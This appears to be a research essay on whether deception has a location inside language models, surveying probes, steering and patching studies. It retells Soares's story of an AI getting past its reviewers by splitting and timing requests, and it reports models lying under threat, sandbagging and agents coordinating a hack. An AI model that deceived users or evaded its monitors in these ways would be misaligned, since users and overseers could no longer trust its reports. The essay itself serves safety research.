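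Both the heads and the neurons seem to belong to the mechanism, so whether activation patching found the right part depends on what the researcher wanted to know. Someone who wants to block a signal might choose the heads, while someone who wants to know what training changed should look at the neurons. Weight patching can only find differences between the base model and the trained one, so it would miss any part of the mechanism that training left unchanged. Sun and colleagues also ranked components by how far they moved the model's internal state towards a direction associated with following the instruction, so a poorly chosen direction would make the rankings unreliable.

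### What a certificate covers

Some of the disagreement between experiments could just be chance. Researchers often test a circuit on a batch of prompts, look at the result, and decide whether to run more. If they stop when the number looks good, an ordinary confidence interval will make them too confident. Asiaee's method gives intervals that remain valid however often researchers look and whenever they stop. It scores each patch by how much of the clean behaviour it brings back,

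recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the preference for the right name in that run, and scores below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1.

For a 13-head version of the name circuit, 102 samples were enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that average recovery was at least 90%. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 357 samples. Experiments of this size take little compute, so there is little reason to report a circuit's score without a confidence interval.

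However, the three-head circuit also reached both thresholds, after 110 and 840 samples. The certificates can't show which circuit is the mechanism, or whether there is only one. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from establishing that it captures the causal structure.

A certificate also applies only to the interventions the researchers chose. Asiaee compressed a small digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared it with the original while swapping units' activity between images. The best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when a tenth of the units were swapped, but only 69% of the time when half were.

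### Three successful tests on three kinds of prompt

Baumgartner and Casini's two-route system shows how a part can pass every test yet transmit nothing, if each test is run in a different context. For a language model, the contexts could be kinds of prompt. Suppose researchers think a certain neuron makes a model reply in French when the user writes in French.

- They ablate the neuron on chat prompts, and the French replies stop. But on these prompts the neuron is always on, whatever the user's language, and a French reply requires both the neuron and a separate attention head that detects French.
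- They switch the neuron on for coding prompts, and the model replies in French. But on these prompts the neuron is normally off, whatever the user's language.
- They probe the neuron on long documents, and its activity tracks the user's language. But on these prompts only the attention head affects the reply.

All the tests succeed, and their results match, because the neuron only takes its two normal values. But the user's language doesn't affect the reply through the neuron on any of these prompts.

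As before, the researchers could fix this by using the same prompts throughout and blocking the other route. They could write each prompt in French and in English, run the model on the French version, and set the neuron to its value from the English version while holding the attention head at its French value. On chat and coding prompts, the neuron has the same value in both versions, so nothing changes. On documents, its value changes, but the reply doesn't depend on it. The neuron therefore fails the test on all three kinds of prompt, which is the correct result.

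Patching between closely matched prompts does most of this automatically, which is a good reason to trust it more than separate results from ablation, steering and probing. Wang and colleagues had this protection because they took their replacement activity from sentences with the same template. Patching from unrelated text doesn't provide it. If researchers patched the neuron's value from an English document into a French chat, the neuron would switch off and the French reply would disappear, just as in the misleading ablation.

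However, blocking a route may put the network as a whole in an unnatural state. The neuron has its English value while the attention head has its French one. Each value is within its natural range, but perhaps no real prompt produces both together.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Even clean experiments can mislead if researchers study the wrong behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so researchers can check what the methods reveal.

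In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games, and someone might be tempted to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors".

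Donkey Kong won't start without these transistors, but they belong to circuits that do simple things like adding two digits, and an untested game might need them too. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, because the behaviour would then have corresponded to something the parts do.

Completing a sentence with the right name is closer to a single operation than playing a video game is, which may be part of why the circuit has held up reasonably well. But what a head seems to do still depends on the task. Some heads in the circuit are induction heads, which researchers already knew from repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, these heads help the model predict "B". In the name circuit, other heads use the induction heads' output to find the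 position of the repeated name, so a researcher who had studied only this task would probably have described the induction heads as heads for locating names.

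## Whether deception is the kind of thing that has a location

A language model may have no part dedicated to deceiving people, just as no transistor in an old games chip is dedicated to starting Donkey Kong. How likely this is depends on what deception is and what a system needs to do it. Researchers have to settle both questions before running experiments, because the answers determine which prompts count as examples of deception.

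### Deceiving, lying and being wrong

One definition of deception is causing or trying to cause a false belief because that belief serves some end. This is close to what Williams and colleagues describe as the standard view in philosophy, that deceiving is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. But the first definition depends on what the false belief is for instead of what the deceiver intends, so it leaves open what kind of mind a deceiver must have. Philosophers still argue about borderline cases. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), they disagree about whether keeping someone from learning something true is enough to count as deception.

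Lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The encyclopedia entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that nobody can therefore lie by leaving something out, although silence can be a lie if people have agreed on what it will mean. People can also deceive without lying, as a footballer does with a feint.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant could end up saying something false, or leaving the user with a false belief, in several ways:

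| What happens | The statement is false | The model represents it as false | It aims at a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Error:* it mistakenly reports that the bug is fixed | Yes | No | No |
| *Fiction or role-play:* at the user's request, it writes a scene in which a programmer lies about a bug | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Accident:* it says that the tests pass, and the user wrongly takes this to mean that everything works | No | No | No |
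| *Lie:* it reports an unfixed bug as fixed so that the user will approve the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Selective report:* it mentions only the tests that passed so that the user will approve the work | No | No | Yes |

A detector that responds whenever a model outputs a statement that the model represents as false will catch lies. But it will also flag fiction, and it will miss reports that mislead by omission, in which every sentence is true. Researchers who compare false statements with true ones are therefore studying falsehood, and they need further evidence that their results apply to deception.

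Withholding information isn't always deception either. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that researchers might label deceptive. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Only the first clearly fits the definition above, because a model can decline to give an address or a diagnosis without making the user believe anything false.

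### Whether a model can deceive at all

Traditional definitions of deception require an intention, and lying also requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions. Williams and colleagues note that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have any of these. One way around this is to say that a model deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers that users will predictably misunderstand, whatever is happening inside it. That definition might be enough for a regulator who wants to protect users. But if internal states make no difference to whether a model is deceptive, there is little reason to look for deception inside it.

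The alternative is to look for states that play the same role as beliefs and intentions. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a state which carries information is a belief only if the system uses it, so a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones may not have found what the model believes. They later proposed four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to different degrees.

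We can treat ends in the same way. If a model misleads users because this gets its work approved, it should stop when misleading them no longer has that result. The end can be as simple as being evaluated as truthful, which was the language models' goal in the experiments in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023). The paper also gives a formal definition of deception for AI agents.

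### What deceiving takes

On this functional reading, a model that deceives someone needs four things:

- a representation of what is true
- a prediction of what the audience will believe after hearing one thing or another
- an end that a false belief would serve
- a way to choose words that will produce that belief.

Honest work also needs most of the abilities that deception needs. To explain tides to a child, a model has to represent how tides work, predict how the child will understand each explanation, and choose its words accordingly. To correct a misconception, it also has to represent a belief as false and as someone else's. Even a plan to produce a false belief can be harmless, as when a detective story leads the reader to suspect the wrong person.

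A model that deceives may contain nothing specific to deception. For example, an assistant might always give whichever report is more likely to get its work approved, whether or not that report is true.

| Situation | Chance of approval if it says "fixed" | Chance of approval if it says "not fixed" | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug is fixed | 90% | 10% | "Fixed" (true) |
| The bug isn't fixed, and the user won't check | 90% | 10% | "Fixed" (false) |
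| The bug isn't fixed, and the user will check | 0% | 10% | "Not fixed" (true) |

The assistant compares the same two numbers every time. It must track whether the bug is fixed, because that determines what a check would reveal, but no step in the procedure is for deceiving anyone. Removing the comparison would stop the true reports as well as the false ones.

### Three hypotheses

Deception could still have a location in a real model, in either of two ways. The model might have a *dedicated part* that works out what false belief to produce and how, and does little else. Or it might have a small *switch*, perhaps a single direction in its activations, that directs shared abilities towards misleading someone. The third hypothesis is that there is *no part* for deception, and that it happens when general ability meets a situation in which misleading pays. These hypotheses predict different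 experimental results:

| | Dedicated part | Switch | No part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ablation** | Removing the part leaves honest work intact, but the model can no longer deceive even on request. | Removing the switch stops the model from starting to deceive, but it can still write a convincing con artist. | Any removal that reliably stops deception also damages honest work. |
| **Probing** | A probe on the part responds to deception and ignores fiction and honest persuasion. | A probe on the switch does this, but probes on the shared parts also respond to honest tasks. | Probes pick up the ingredients of deception, or quirks of the prompts that researchers trained them on. |
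| **Transfer to new settings** | Probes and ablations keep working. | They keep working where the same switch is in use. | They work unreliably, and deception appears wherever it pays. |

None of these results is decisive alone. Self-repair can make an ablation fail even if a specific part of the network is responsible for deception. A probe might work in many settings because it detects falsehood, which most lies have in common, and this could happen under any of the three hypotheses. To rule that out, researchers need control tasks in which the model is honest but which involve the same ingredients, including falsehood.

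A more informative experiment might be to make deception pointless and then try to cause it anyway. Suppose the assistant reports truthfully because it knows the user will check its work. If one part of the network switches deception on, activating that part should make the assistant try to mislead the user even though it has nothing to gain. If there is no such part, researchers could still get a false report by changing what the assistant predicts about the user, but they would have changed its beliefs about the situation instead of turning on deception.

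Whether deception has a location may also vary between models, or between kinds of deception in one model. If developers train a model to lie whenever a code word appears, training may well create a switch that detects the code word. Researchers who found that switch would learn little about a model that started to mislead people because doing so helped it succeed at its tasks.

### Deep deceptiveness

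In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, makes the strongest case that deception isn't located in any one part of a network. He argues that if deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find it. Developers can train the AI to avoid thoughts that look deceptive, but training it to stop finding and using helpful facts would make it useless.

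Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that resembles deception.

1. The AI finds that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but whenever the AI gets close to this thought, its training cuts the thought off.
2. A general routine for dealing with stalled work restates the problem as an abstract graph. Some of the nodes stand for the operators, and some of the numbers represent how carefully each operator tends to check.
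3. A general search routine finds a solution in the graph, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first.

The AI has now found a way past its reviewers, although each routine it used is also useful for honest work. The developers never trained it to avoid deceptive solutions in graphs, and doing so might damage its ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares concludes that success at making a less capable AI avoid deception is weak evidence about what will happen when it learns more abstract ways to solve problems.

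Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable. Developers could try to build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve. Or they could try to make sure its ways of thinking never combine to exploit the benefits of deception, but Soares thinks this would take a much deeper understanding of the AI than people who propose simply penalizing deception seem to expect.

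In the story, there could still be something inside the AI to find. The graph represents which operators check carefully, and a researcher who knew how to read it could see that the plan depends on this. A detector trained on openly deceptive thoughts would miss the plan because it is in a different format. But a detector broad enough to catch it might also respond to a lot of innocent planning about other people.

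A different objection came from a commenter on the post, who said that the AI in the story applies all its intelligence to the laboratory work and none to being honest. If it also wanted to be honest, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and treat any it found as a reason to change the plan. Another commenter argued that because deception is a relation between the AI and a person, the AI could recognize it as a bad consequence and avoid it by ordinary planning. The commenters seem right about what such an AI would do, but they don't explain how to build one, and rewarding an AI for honesty can look just like rewarding it for not getting caught.

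The replies also suggest that honesty might have a location even if deception doesn't. In Soares's story, the mechanism that cuts off deceptive thoughts is a part of the AI, and removing it would make the AI deceive more. A researcher who found that changing one direction makes a model more deceptive might therefore have weakened something that normally restrains deception. Calling that direction the source of deception would be the reverse of treating spark plugs as sputter suppressors, because it would mistake a suppressor for a source.

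### Brain scans of people who lie

Neuroscientists have looked for where lying happens in the human brain for more than two decades, mostly with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They typically scan people lying and telling the truth, then look for regions that are more active during the lies.

Meta-analyses of brain-imaging studies find regions associated with deception. In *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception*, Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2009) compared these regions with those associated with three general abilities: holding information in mind, suppressing a response and switching between tasks. Ten of the 13 deception regions were associated with at least one of these abilities. The exceptions included the inferior parietal lobule on both sides of the brain.

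*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) combined 45 studies and found seven clusters of activity. Most were also associated with other things, such as attention, language, working memory and pain. The supramarginal gyrus, part of the inferior parietal lobule, had no significant association of this sort, so Meier and colleagues suggest it is a key region for deception. It is the best candidate for a part dedicated to deception, but the evidence is thin. They inferred its role partly from which regions tend to be active together across all kinds of tasks, and such co-activation can't show that deception depends on it. They also cite work that links the same area to working memory and to understanding other people's minds.

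More than half of the combined studies instructed people to lie. Someone who denies having a playing card because an experimenter told them to may not be trying to make anyone believe anything, which is closer to role-play than to deception. The card is also one they picked or memorized, and some of the same prefrontal areas become more active when people just look at an item they have memorized, so some of the activity may reflect memory rather than lying.

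Experiments with real opponents avoid some of these problems. They can also include deception by telling the truth, in which a player sends a true message expecting the opponent not to believe it. *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) found that intending to deceive raised activity in the temporoparietal junction, an area involved in understanding other minds, whether the message was true or false. This replicated an earlier study, *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, which found more activity in the right temporoparietal junction during simple lies. But in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, the same area was more active when people told the truth. It may be responding to thinking about the opponent, which an honest player also has to do.

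Even a region that is reliably active during lies may be a poor sign of lying. Suppose it is active for 80% of lies and 30% of truthful answers, and one answer in ten is a lie. Out of 100 answers, it would be active for 8 lies and 27 truthful answers, so fewer than a quarter of the answers that activate it would be lies.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. Participants could earn more by persuading another player to pick the option that paid that player less. In one game they did this with a false claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In a control game with the same payoffs, they could only state a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", which can be selfish but isn't a false claim about the payoffs.

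A classifier trained on whole-brain activity in the deception game distinguished a new participant's lies from truths 79% of the time. It also distinguished selfish choices from generous ones in the control game 70% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference in accuracy. The classifier couldn't reliably distinguish a lie from a choice that was merely selfish.

Lee and colleagues then removed what the two games had in common. If **b** is the list of weights that the classifier gives to each point in the brain, and **c** records how activity at each point varied with selfishness in the control game, the corrected weights are

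b′ = b − ((b · c) / (c · c)) c

This makes b′ · c zero, so in that data the corrected reading no longer varies with selfishness. It still distinguished lies from truths on single trials, scoring 56% where guessing gives 50%, and it now distinguished lies from selfish choices, scoring 53%. Activity at the back of the left visual cortex stopped being useful for prediction, while activity in the superior frontal gyrus kept some of its predictive power.

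So something in the brain seems to distinguish deception from selfishness, which counts against the strongest version of the no-part hypothesis, at least for people. But the signal is weak, and the correction removes only what the control game shares with the deception game. The remaining signal might reflect, for example, discomfort at saying something false. Researchers could apply the same correction to a probe in a language model, using fiction and honest persuasion as controls.

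These scans only detect activity, while electrical stimulation comes closer to an intervention. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports that stimulating the right inferior frontal cortex made people's true and false answers more alike, but so did giving them more to think about. That fits the idea that lying draws on a general ability that other demanding tasks also require.

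### How large the whole is

So far, the whole has been a single model or brain, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer and then read it as input. If the reasoning includes "the user never runs the tests, so I can say that they pass", the plan is in the text, and no component has to carry it from one step to the next. An experimenter can treat that sentence like a component by deleting or replacing it and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it in another way, so the written reasoning doesn't always show what produced the answer.

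Other parts of the behaviour can originate further from the final sentence. The goal might come from a developer's instruction to get the work approved by any means. The prediction about the audience might come from a note that the model saved weeks earlier, recording that this user doesn't check reports on Fridays. A researcher who searched only the activations behind the final sentence would find the model using these texts much as it would use any other instruction or note.

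Deception can also be spread across several agents. Suppose one agent leaves the failed tests out of its summary so that the user will approve the work, and another agent turns the summary into a report in good faith. The user is deceived, but nothing inside the agent that wrote the report represents any of its statements as false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack through a shared message board, although Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Soares mentions an even simpler way for the problem to move, in which an AI writes another AI without copying over the mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts.

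Wimsatt's advice to move the boundary and see whether the results change is especially useful for studying deception. If a probe works on a model that answers immediately but fails once the model can write notes or consult other agents, the original boundary left out something the explanation needs. The deception may still have a location within the wider boundary, such as one agent or one line in a file. A search of a single model's activations can therefore fail to find the source of the deception even though it is identifiable.

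## What experiments on deception have located

Researchers who want to study deception inside a model first have to get the model to deceive someone. If they tell it to lie, the part they find may just be one that follows instructions. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, instead gave models a reason to deceive. They built five environments in which the model knows something the other party doesn't.

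| Environment | Why deceiving pays | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Bluffing helps the player win | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
| Maze | The guide earns money for each instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment advice | The worst product pays the highest commission | Recommending that product |
| Used-car sale | Only the seller knows about the defects | Hiding or playing down a defect |
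| Job offer | A better rival offer would improve the terms | Claiming a better rival offer than the real one |

The state of the game determines the labels, so nobody has to guess what the model intended. But some labels cover more than deception. As Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, a guide that gets lost in the maze receives the same label as one that prolongs the walk for money.

### The sentence that commits a model to deceiving

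The four models in the study have between 7 and 20 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they act. Merrill and Srivastava cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If 10 of 50 continuations end in deception when the text stops just before a sentence, and 40 of 50 when it includes that sentence, the sentence has raised the rate by 60 percentage points. They call any rise of more than 30 points a commitment juncture.

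These sentences come, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The majority of human readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when they saw only the text before such a sentence, and in 79% when they also saw the sentence. But in three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such sentence. In those traces, deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the start.

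To find out which parts of the model are responsible, Merrill and Srivastava took the deceptive sentence at each juncture and an honest continuation of the same text, and copied the activity of attention heads from the honest version into the deceptive one. Using only the card game, they chose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence. (Halving it makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely.)

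| Model | Heads in the set | Share of all heads | Deceptive traces with a juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% | 40.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% | 26.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% | 16.0% |

Patching these heads lowered the probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games, depending on the model, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four environments. Patching random sets of heads of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. In that model, pushing the selected heads in an averaged deceptive direction also lowered the probability by 50.6%, so part of the effect there may come simply from disturbing the heads.

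The best evidence so far that models have a switch for deception is that heads chosen on a card game also matter when a model sells cars. But these heads may instead help a model settle on any course of action, honest or not. Merrill and Srivastava leave it to future work to test whether commitments to wrong answers or unsafe plans use the same mechanism. Their controls don't rule out either explanation, because they compared honest activity from the same text with deceptive activity from unrelated texts, so the two differed in both honesty and source text. Copying activity from a *different deceptive* continuation of the same text would be more informative. If that lowered the probability of the original continuation as much as honest activity did, the heads would be carrying the choice of sentence, whether or not it was honest.

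Making a deceptive sentence less likely also doesn't necessarily reduce deception, because the model can deceive with another sentence. Merrill and Srivastava tested this in R1-Distill Qwen-7B by steering the selected heads in an honest direction while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. The share of continuations that were deceptive fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They started from only ten points per environment, all with a high risk of deception. Stronger or longer steering might reduce deception further.

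They also trained classifiers to predict junctures and tested them in an environment the classifiers had never seen. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used the words of the reasoning reached at most 0.544. Those that used attention patterns reached between 0.64 and 0.73, and adding other internal activity raised the best result to 0.755. Some internal signal does transfer between settings, but far too weakly for a reliable alarm.

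### Features for keeping secrets

A transcoder replaces an MLP block and approximates its output using many features, only a few of which are active at once. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, applied ready-made transcoders to Qwen3-4B. In each of 100 prompts, they gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word.

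They traced features from words like "hidden" and "confidential" towards the output, and kept the ones that flipped the model's reply when steered. This gave them 112 features, and the ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts. Steering these ten downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been withholding it. Steering them upwards worked less well. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it.

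Two of the ten, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had many more connections into the other features. Lim and colleagues steered this pair alone and compared it with all 28 pairs from the other eight.

| | The two central features | Average of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Steered down: withheld word revealed | 100% | 45.8% |
| Steered up: revealed word withheld | 17.3% | 3.7% |

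This is a demanding comparison, because every feature in the control pairs had already flipped some reply, but it doesn't show what steering unrelated features would do. The steering was also extreme. Lim and colleagues tried only one strength, which multiplies a feature's activity by six when steering up and by minus four when steering down. Features like these don't normally go below zero, so the experiment breaks the matching condition, which might explain why steering up sometimes had the reverse effect.

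A more basic problem with the label is that a model can keep a secret without deceiving anyone. The result suggests a switch for secrecy rather than deception, and an honest assistant also needs one.

### A direction that makes a reasoning model lie

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B a true or false statement, told it that it would be deleted if it leaked the truth, and asked it a yes-or-no question about the statement. The model lied at least 60% of the time on every topic. For 400 statements, they recorded the model's activity with and without the threat and extracted the main direction of difference at each of the 64 layers. A classifier based on these directions detected deception with 89% accuracy.

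That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction that recorded only the presence of a threat could also have scored well. The test compared the threatening prompt with one that said the model could choose to lie or be honest, and the model never lied in reply to the second prompt unless steered.

The steering experiment is better evidence because it removes the threat. When Wang, Zhang and Sun added the direction in layers 39 to 55, the model went from never lying to lying 40% of the time, and 8% of replies broke the rules of the task. In one example, the steered model's reasoning treated the sentence about choosing as a hint that the user wanted a lie. The direction may therefore work by changing how the model interprets its instructions.

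Wang, Zhang and Sun also tried role-play, in which the model had a professional role and a secret, such as smuggling contraband into a prison. Another language model rated each answer's dishonesty from 0 to 1. Steering one way lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, and steering the other way raised it to 0.83. Together, these results favour a switch over a dedicated part, but the direction acts across 17 layers, so it isn't a precise location. The researchers say they didn't pinpoint the components involved.

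### Heads that help a model lie and heads that help it object

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie, for example about the capital of Australia, and traced how it produced the answer. Much of the computation happens at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Information about the subject of the question reaches these tokens at around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them at around layers 11 and 12. The result moves to the last token before the answer at around layer 13. The model doesn't use the formatting tokens in this way when it answers truthfully.

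Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to its usual error rate on such questions. The effect carried over to longer conversations. These heads seem to be dedicated to lying, but the model would also answer truthfully if zeroing them kept it from processing the instruction to lie. An experimenter could test for this by checking whether the same ablation stops the model from following other instructions, such as answering in rhyme.

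Silencing heads had the opposite effect in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey ranked the heads in each of twelve open models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. In a typical model, about two-thirds of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after).

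So these heads seem to help the model object to a falsehood. Some of them also rank highly when a model lies on instruction, with an overlap of 25% to 74% across seven models. A researcher who saw only that overlap might have called them lying heads and removed them, which would have made the model less honest. They appear to carry a signal that something is false, which both honesty and deception use. All three hypotheses allow honesty and deception to share components, so this result doesn't favor any of them.

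In the 70-billion-parameter models, ablating the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, but restoring their activity still did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, and an OR gate would be expected to produce the same pattern. If the pattern holds generally, most of these studies may make deception look easier to remove than it is, because they use small models.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which Llama 3.3 70B lies about which faction it belongs to. The experimenters searched for features with labels related to deception, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and steered them up and down, but the model went on lying. The automatic labels might be wrong, the features might not capture the mechanism, or other features might compensate. The result is a good reason not to trust a feature because of its name, but it isn't strong evidence that no particular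 part of the model is responsible for deception.

Other claims concern how lying unfolds across layers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a feature in layer 16 that is active almost only when the model is instructed to be truthful, and one in layer 32 that responds mainly to instructions to deceive. The paper suggests that the middle layers suppress the truth and later ones amplify the falsehood. The differences in activity fit that account, but they would also appear if these features only represented which instruction the model had received.

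### Probes for strategic deception

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The experimenters instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it the same factual statement in both cases. They train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last few tokens so that the probe can't just learn whether the finished statement is true.

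*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). The switch hypothesis predicts such strong transfer from sentences about unrelated subjects like blue whales.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They also tried 16 more specific pairs of instructions, each aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Here are five of the ten results:

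| Test | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The average over all ten was 0.689 with the original instructions. The best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best specific probe for each test reached 0.797, but that choice could only be made after seeing the results. The sandbagging score fell almost to chance. Gemma 2 9B is fairly small, which may account for some of the drop.

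Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data did much better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the information was present in each set, but the sets didn't share a single direction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception comes in several kinds, and that developers should match probes to the kind they worry about. Their specific probes did fall into a few clusters with similar readings, so there could still be several switches. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, which they take as a sign that the probes detect the intent to deceive. But it might only show that a probe trained to tell two instructions apart depends heavily on which two are used.

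In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found worse transfer in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained six types of probe on labelled lies and tested them on four other kinds. Average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93. The comparison isn't exact, because these probes read the model's activity after a follow-up question. Adding nonlinear terms to the probe didn't help overall.

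On questions about hazardous tasks, where the lie is to deny knowing the answer, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.14. A useless probe would score about 0.5, so this one was detecting a real difference but giving honest replies higher deception scores than lies. Perhaps a polite denial resembles the honest replies in the training data.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its false alarm rate is kept low. The probes in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsified reports by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. But when the experimenters set the threshold so that only 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probes caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% they caught 18.9%.

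### What a probe picks up

The *AgentDecept* experiment also shows why a successful probe needn't have found the part of a network that does the deceiving. Gemini produced the deceptive runs, but the experimenters replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe worked even though GLM was only processing a record of Gemini's deception.

When a model reads a lie written by someone else, its activations contain information about the lie because it has processed the text. When a model writes a lie itself, later layers also process what it has already written, so a probe may detect the model's record of the lie rather than whatever produced it. Such a probe can still be useful for monitoring, but ablating the direction it uses may not stop the lying.

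The false alarms support the same conclusion. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged a lot of ordinary fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. Something about the situation, perhaps the pressure to lie, triggered the probe.

### The shortage of trustworthy examples

To test a deception detector, researchers need some examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such examples.

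Part of the problem is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. To show that deception is strategic, researchers have to change what the audience knows and see whether the model adapts, which few do.

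Role-play makes labelling harder still. One test in the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but its answer included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider trading test has a similar weakness, since it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. If the model treats these scenarios as fiction, a detector that doesn't flag its false statements as deception is arguably correct.

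A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But Gemini readily dropped the MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. A benchmark that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be mislabelling a sincere mistake. The same problem could affect the highest score in the table of probe results above, which comes from a game in which models make false claims about themselves, including about whether they are human.

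Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Detecting statements that a model believes are false avoids questions about intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Current models often reveal deception in their written reasoning, but if researchers label responses using that reasoning, they will mark any deception it doesn't mention as honest. Training a model to hold a false belief doesn't guarantee that it will hold it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their words, though it is also hard to explain why an agent did something. Detectors trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm that without examples of strategic deception.

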